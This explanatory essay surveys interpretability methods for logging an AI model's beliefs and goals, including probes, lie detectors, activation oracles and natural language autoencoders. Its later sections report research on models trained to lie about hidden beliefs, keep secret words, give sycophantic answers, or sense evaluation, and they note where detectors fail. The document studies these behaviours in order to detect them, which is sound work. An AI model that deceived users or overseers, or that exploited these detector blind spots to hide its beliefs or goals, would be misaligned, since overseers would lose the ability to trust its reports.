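4. Action: moving the queen to f8.

*Credence* is degree of belief, so the program is 80% confident that the move wins.

A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or it is Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore log only the judgments that are active at the time, or let people search for the ones they care about. Ideally the log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

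In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis suggested that each such entry give a person's degree of belief or desire at a particular time and express the proposition in a sentence of our language or the person's own. Chalmers doesn't want to limit the log to these languages, though he concedes that new notation may only imperfectly capture propositions that neither can express. The chess log avoids this problem because people already have words for queens, squares and winning. If the program also judged positions by a pattern that no player had named, nobody could yet write an entry about it.

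Existing tools can produce small pieces of a log. Chalmers discusses a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues used to find where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the activations for the tower's name, then restored the originals a few at a time to see which brought back the answer "Paris". One of the middle layers was especially important, and after they edited it, the model placed the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there.

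Recording this as a new belief, *the Eiffel Tower is in Rome*, may overstate what changed. The edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". A person with the belief would presumably name Rome when asked where the tower is, and name the tower when asked which tower Rome has. The edit may have changed what the model associates with the words "Eiffel Tower" without giving it a general belief about where the tower is.

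### Greg, Italy and a choice of relation

Meng's method handles one fact at a time. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead built propositions out of parts. Suppose a language model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." Their method has four steps:

1. A name probe checks the activations at each word and finds "Greg" and "Laura". Each name on its list has a direction in activation space, and the probe picks the name whose direction matches best, or none if every match is weak.
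2. A country probe finds "Italy" and "Peru" in the same way.
3. A *binding* score measures how strongly each country goes with each name. "Italy" should score higher with "Greg" than with "Laura".
4. The program puts the best pairs together and outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru).

The binding score relies on an earlier finding that the activation for "Greg" is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the name and one that marks which person in the text it belongs to. The activation for "Italy" contains a matching mark. To find the marks, the researchers erased the difference between the two people's marks, which made the model's answers about who lived where no better than chance. They then looked for changes to the activations that restored the right answers, and found that changing 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions was enough. Swapping two people's activations in those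 dimensions made the model swap their countries, so the model uses this information.

People chose almost everything else in advance. Feng and colleagues listed 14 to 60 each of names, countries, jobs and foods, and allowed three relations: LivesIn, WorksAs and LikesToEat. The program outputs LivesIn whenever it pairs a name with a country, because no other relation on the list involves countries. It doesn't read the relation from the activations. If a text described Greg as banned from Italy, and the model bound the two words together, the program would still output LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The model might well represent the difference between living in a country and being banned from it, but the program cannot output that difference.

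The researchers trained the probes on template sentences about two people and tested them on other texts. The table compares the probes with asking the model questions. The score is the number of correct propositions a method found, divided by the number that appear in either its list or the correct list. If a method gives six propositions and five of them are among the six correct ones, it scores 5/7, or 0.71.

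| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The last two rows are the best argument for looking inside a model, because its activations still recorded who lived where even when its answers became unreliable or entirely wrong. But the probes got all six propositions right in only 55% of the short stories, and the binding score didn't clearly separate the second and third people when a text had three.

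A record of what a text describes is also not yet a belief that the description is true, since the model would presumably form a similar record if Greg were a character in a novel. Chalmers calls the method "highly regimented and far from open-ended", though he thinks it points in a useful direction.

### Looking for truth itself

A belief log also has to distinguish the propositions a model accepts from the ones it merely reads. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried to do this by training probes on sentences that people had labeled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the experiment with Meta's language model LLaMA 30B. They used about 16,000 sentences on seven topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They trained probes on six topics and tested them on the seventh. They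 did this for three layers near the end of the model, keeping the best of ten probes each time.

The probes did fairly well until the researchers added negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover the three layers.

| Test sentences | Science facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
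| Negated sentences, after extra training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would give about 50%. In the last row, the probes were also trained on the original sentences about the same topic and on negated sentences about the other topic. A probe that ignored the negation would be right about 18% of the time on negated science facts, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the original sentences. The probes did better than that, but they clearly weren't tracking whether the sentences were true.

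Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method takes a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimize

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", and researchers have to decide this afterward.

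*Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of Levinstein and Herrmann's work, reports that probes on LLaMA reached low losses but were only 50 to 57% accurate. The lowest possible score is 50%, because anyone who gets less can reverse the labels. Burns and colleagues often got over 80% accuracy with other models.

Many properties besides truth would satisfy the formula. In an imaginary world where the earth is flat and the moon is a lamp, exactly one of each statement and its negation is still true, so a probe for *true in that world* would also be coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann think there are too many such properties for coherence to single out the model's beliefs.

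The formula also makes the probe's probabilities a poor guide to credence. Suppose a probe gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, for a loss of 0.16. Giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead cuts the loss to 0.0001, however unsure the model is. So even if a probe found the model's beliefs, its probabilities wouldn't justify an entry like "credence 0.8".

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, responded to these failures by proposing four standards for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree:

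- *Accuracy:* it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence:* it respects logic and paraphrase. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike.
- *Uniformity:* the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use:* the model relies on it as one relies on a belief. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false", the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

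None of these is enough by itself. Tests of accuracy need sentences whose truth people have settled, and on such sentences *true* is hard to separate from *true and easy to check online* or *accepted by scientists*. These properties differ on disputed questions, where people would most like to know what a model thinks. Use is hard to test because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, which will use them differently.

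Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, and researchers would then have trouble reading its beliefs even though it had some. The standard could become easier to meet as methods improve.

The standards are good tests of whether a model treats a sentence as true, but they don't show what the sentence means to the model. As in the vault, a state that meets all four could still mean *looks like a diamond* instead of *is a diamond*. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest studying how a model represents possibilities, since most experiments have tested only natural-language sentences.

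### How far truth probes generalize

Researchers have since made progress with negation. *Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper that responds to the earlier failures, presents a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complicated lies with 95% accuracy. The classifier uses two directions in activation space. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other separates them in the opposite order when a statement contains a negation.

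An example shows how this could push a probe below chance. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations contain t in one direction and 2tn in another. On ordinary statements, a probe that adds the two gets t + 2t = 3t, so it classifies every statement correctly. On negated statements it gets t − 2t = −t, so it classifies every true statement as false. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can learn to use t alone.

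*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports almost exactly this reversal. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on those facts from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 they got negated facts backward. In the middle layers they worked on both. Levinstein and Herrmann had used only layers near the end, so a different choice of layer might have changed some of their results.

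Truth probes can fail on new types of lies as well as on negation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes tests on Llama 3.3 70B in which probes transferred well among five types of truth but missed *sycophantic* lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type did well on all of them, so the model has directions that cover the whole range. But researchers had to think of sycophancy before they could include it in the training data. Sycophantic lies were closer to the other types in models that had not yet been trained as chatbots.

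To test a lie detector properly, researchers need models that believe the opposite of what they assert. A model that has learned to call the sky green might believe it, or might repeat the sentence without any belief about the sky. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found little evidence that most existing test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 models that mentioned their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but denied them in their answers.

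One of these models had learned to assume that its user was female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine "allée", but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The translation is useful evidence because the choice of word depends on the user's gender, which the prompt doesn't ask about. The best pair of models with gender beliefs showed the intended assumption in 78% of new situations on average, so they had learned more than a few fixed responses.

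The table gives the median *balanced accuracy* of four detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. "Prompted" lies are lies that a model was instructed to tell.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
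| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another model reading the written reasoning | not compared here | 0.82 |

The last detector had an advantage, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to check that the beliefs were there. They acknowledge that this is circular, because anyone who verifies a hidden belief has already detected the lie in some way. Experiments of this kind therefore can't include beliefs that nobody knows how to detect.

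Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. This is encouraging, but the drop in performance on trained lies matters more to anyone worried about a model that conceals what it has learned. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help alongside other tools.

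### Asking another model to read the activations

All of these probes answer questions fixed before training, whereas an *activation oracle* answers new questions in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles by further training a copy of a language model to take activations as input along with a question. To ask whether a film review is positive, for example, a researcher runs the original model on the review, copies some of the model's activations into the oracle, and types the question.

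The oracle adds each copied activation v to its own activation h at a placeholder in the question:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h, which lets one oracle handle activations of very different sizes but discards the original length. An oracle therefore can't report information that a network stores only in the length of a single activation. One small network that repeats sequences of symbols stores their positions in roughly this way.

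The training data contained about a million examples. Some were questions about a chatbot's instructions, such as what tone it should take. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing labeled datasets, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. The correct answers came from texts and people's labels, since nobody had a list of the model's beliefs to train on. An oracle can therefore learn to give the answers people would give, as the reporter in the vault example can.

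Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets, which the oracles had never been trained on. Twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but this was an improvement on the 4% achieved by the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, where a model followed hidden instructions, the oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52%.

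A further test used models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. Given activations from a text that contained only a person's name, oracles for the open models answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" correctly about 14% of the time. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models recalled over 80% of the facts when asked directly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the low scores of their oracles may be partly due to knowledge that was hard for any method to read. Karvonen and colleagues still warn that oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty.

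*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text, so a correct answer may not show that the oracle has read the model's thoughts. Asking about secrets that aren't in the text helps rule this out. The paper also tries to improve oracles with better training conversations, text that the model wrote, and activations from several layers at once.

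More training on the model being read doesn't guarantee that an activation oracle will read it better. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles that differed only in whether their training activations came from an ordinary model or one with a secret word, and reports that oracles can develop blind spots for specific concepts. If such an oracle doesn't mention a concept, an auditor learns little about whether the model represents it.

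The person asking can also reintroduce a fixed inventory by limiting the possible answers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment" (being tested or doing real work). One version of the question allowed only these two answers. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the options, which corrects for a bias toward whichever option comes last. Averaging doesn't help if the model has no view or treats the conversation as a story, because the oracle would still favor one of the two answers to some degree.

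### When text has to rebuild the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that removes both the questions and the labels. It trains two language models together. A *verbalizer* turns an activation into a written description, and a *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the new activation is close to the original. The method uses English text in place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

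In a test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with these descriptions than with other tools. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, reports that researchers also changed a model's output by editing a description, which is evidence that the description captured something the model used. The commentary also warns that descriptions can contain false claims and can vary with the layer.

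A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meaning. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "dog" and "recipe" everywhere. If the reconstructor swaps them back, every activation comes out as before and the reward is unchanged. This is Putnam's permutation argument with words in place of blocks. In practice, "dog" keeps its usual meaning because the verbalizer starts out as an ordinary language model.

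*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that tested this by starting some verbalizers with plausible descriptions and others with implausible ones, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. Training raised the share of plausible descriptions from 0.08% to only 0.7% in the implausible group, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in the other. So in this experiment the reward didn't restore or preserve the ordinary meanings of words. It isn't clear whether the result holds for larger models. The researchers were also careful not to call implausible descriptions false. Nobody has an independent record of what an activation means, so a strange description could in principle be right.

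### Ordinary language as an inventory

Free text is much less restrictive than the lists in propositional probes. A verbalizer can describe Greg as banned from Italy, homesick for Italy or wrongly believed to live there, even if no one has listed these relations. Ordinary language can also describe things it has no single word for. For example, "the number of characters since the last line break" describes what Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks along its curve.

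Still, the description is made of words that people created for their own purposes. Suppose a model groups texts by a mixture of formality, urgency and sentence length, and this mixture affects its answers in a consistent way. A verbalizer might write "formal" because that is the nearest common word. The description would be partly right, but a reader would expect the state to be active in an unhurried, formal essay, where it might be inactive. Someone using a probe can at least see that "formal" was on a list, whereas in free text the word looks like the model's own.

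Researchers can test such a word with texts that are formal but not urgent, much as they tested the label "errors in code" for a learned feature. If the word fails, they can write a longer description. The words of ordinary language therefore seem to be starting points rather than a fixed limit on what anyone can express. However, precise descriptions may become too long to be useful, and the tool may keep choosing the familiar word.

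### New words for machine concepts

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people need new words to understand AI. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. If so, a human word for a machine's concept will often be misleading, and understanding a machine is partly a problem of communication. They recommend creating words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise.

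To show that this is possible, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents each word. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

People chose the concepts that both words express, so these examples show that people can teach a model a word, but not that they can learn one from it. Hewitt and colleagues later came closer to learning words from models by asking them to explain what their new words meant, then testing the explanations by using them in requests. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms. For example, "lack" worked as an instruction to answer briefly, though no English speaker would use it that way. People who read a model's free text may therefore miss that an ordinary word in it has an unusual effect on the model.

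The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. They found positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, and searched for directions in its activations that separated the two. They then kept the directions that passed two tests:

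- *Novelty:* AlphaZero's own games could account for the direction better than human games could.
- *Teachability:* after training on a few example positions, a weaker version of AlphaZero chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions that involved the same concept.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated some of these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices in further examples, and finally they tried to solve a new set of positions.

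| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, though each set had only 12 or 16 positions, and the smallest gain was one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's moves. The result is still impressive, because players at this level rarely have much to learn from a few examples.

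The researchers taught the concepts with examples and didn't need names for them, much as Chrisley proposed to specify some contents by demonstrating a system that has them. This weakens the case that people can't grasp a content if their language has no word for it. But the result doesn't show that the grandmasters acquired the same concept as AlphaZero, because the score measures only moves, and they may have learned another rule that picks the same moves in these positions. Chess also has a clear standard of success, which would be harder to find for a concept about people or politics.

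### Goals and preferences

A model's goals are harder to log than its beliefs. To train a probe for beliefs, researchers can label sentences as true or false. Chalmers points out that they have no similar source of labels for goals unless they already know what the goals are. They can train a model to have a particular goal and then look for it, but a goal that developed unintentionally might take a different form.

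Behavior doesn't easily separate goals from beliefs either. A chess program that moves its queen to f8 may have the goal of winning and believe that the move wins, or have the goal of losing and believe that the move loses. A mistaken log of its beliefs would therefore produce a mistaken log of its goals. The wording of a goal also affects whether the program has made a mistake. If it steers toward a drawn position because its scoring rule wrongly counts the position as a win, it has failed at the goal of winning but succeeded at the goal of reaching a position with a high score.

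Observing more behavior would help an auditor choose between these entries. For example, the auditor could correct the scoring rule in the chess program and see whether the program still heads for the draw. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that language models had preferences, partly because the models did little except produce text and couldn't be offered a bet they cared about. That is less true of current models, which can work for hours as agents and make many choices.

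Some safety arguments would need at least 95% confidence in a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". Cooney and colleagues consider this well out of reach. They also note that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, so even a perfect lie detector would miss it. A search for effects on behavior might still find the goal.

Chalmers separates these questions from the question of whether a system has a mind. In his broad sense of "goal", even a thermostat has one, such as a room temperature of 70 degrees. So an entry marked "goal" would help predict what a system does, but it wouldn't show that the system has desires in the ordinary sense or that anything matters to it. He thinks a log of conscious states would be harder to build, because building one would require a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to consciousness.
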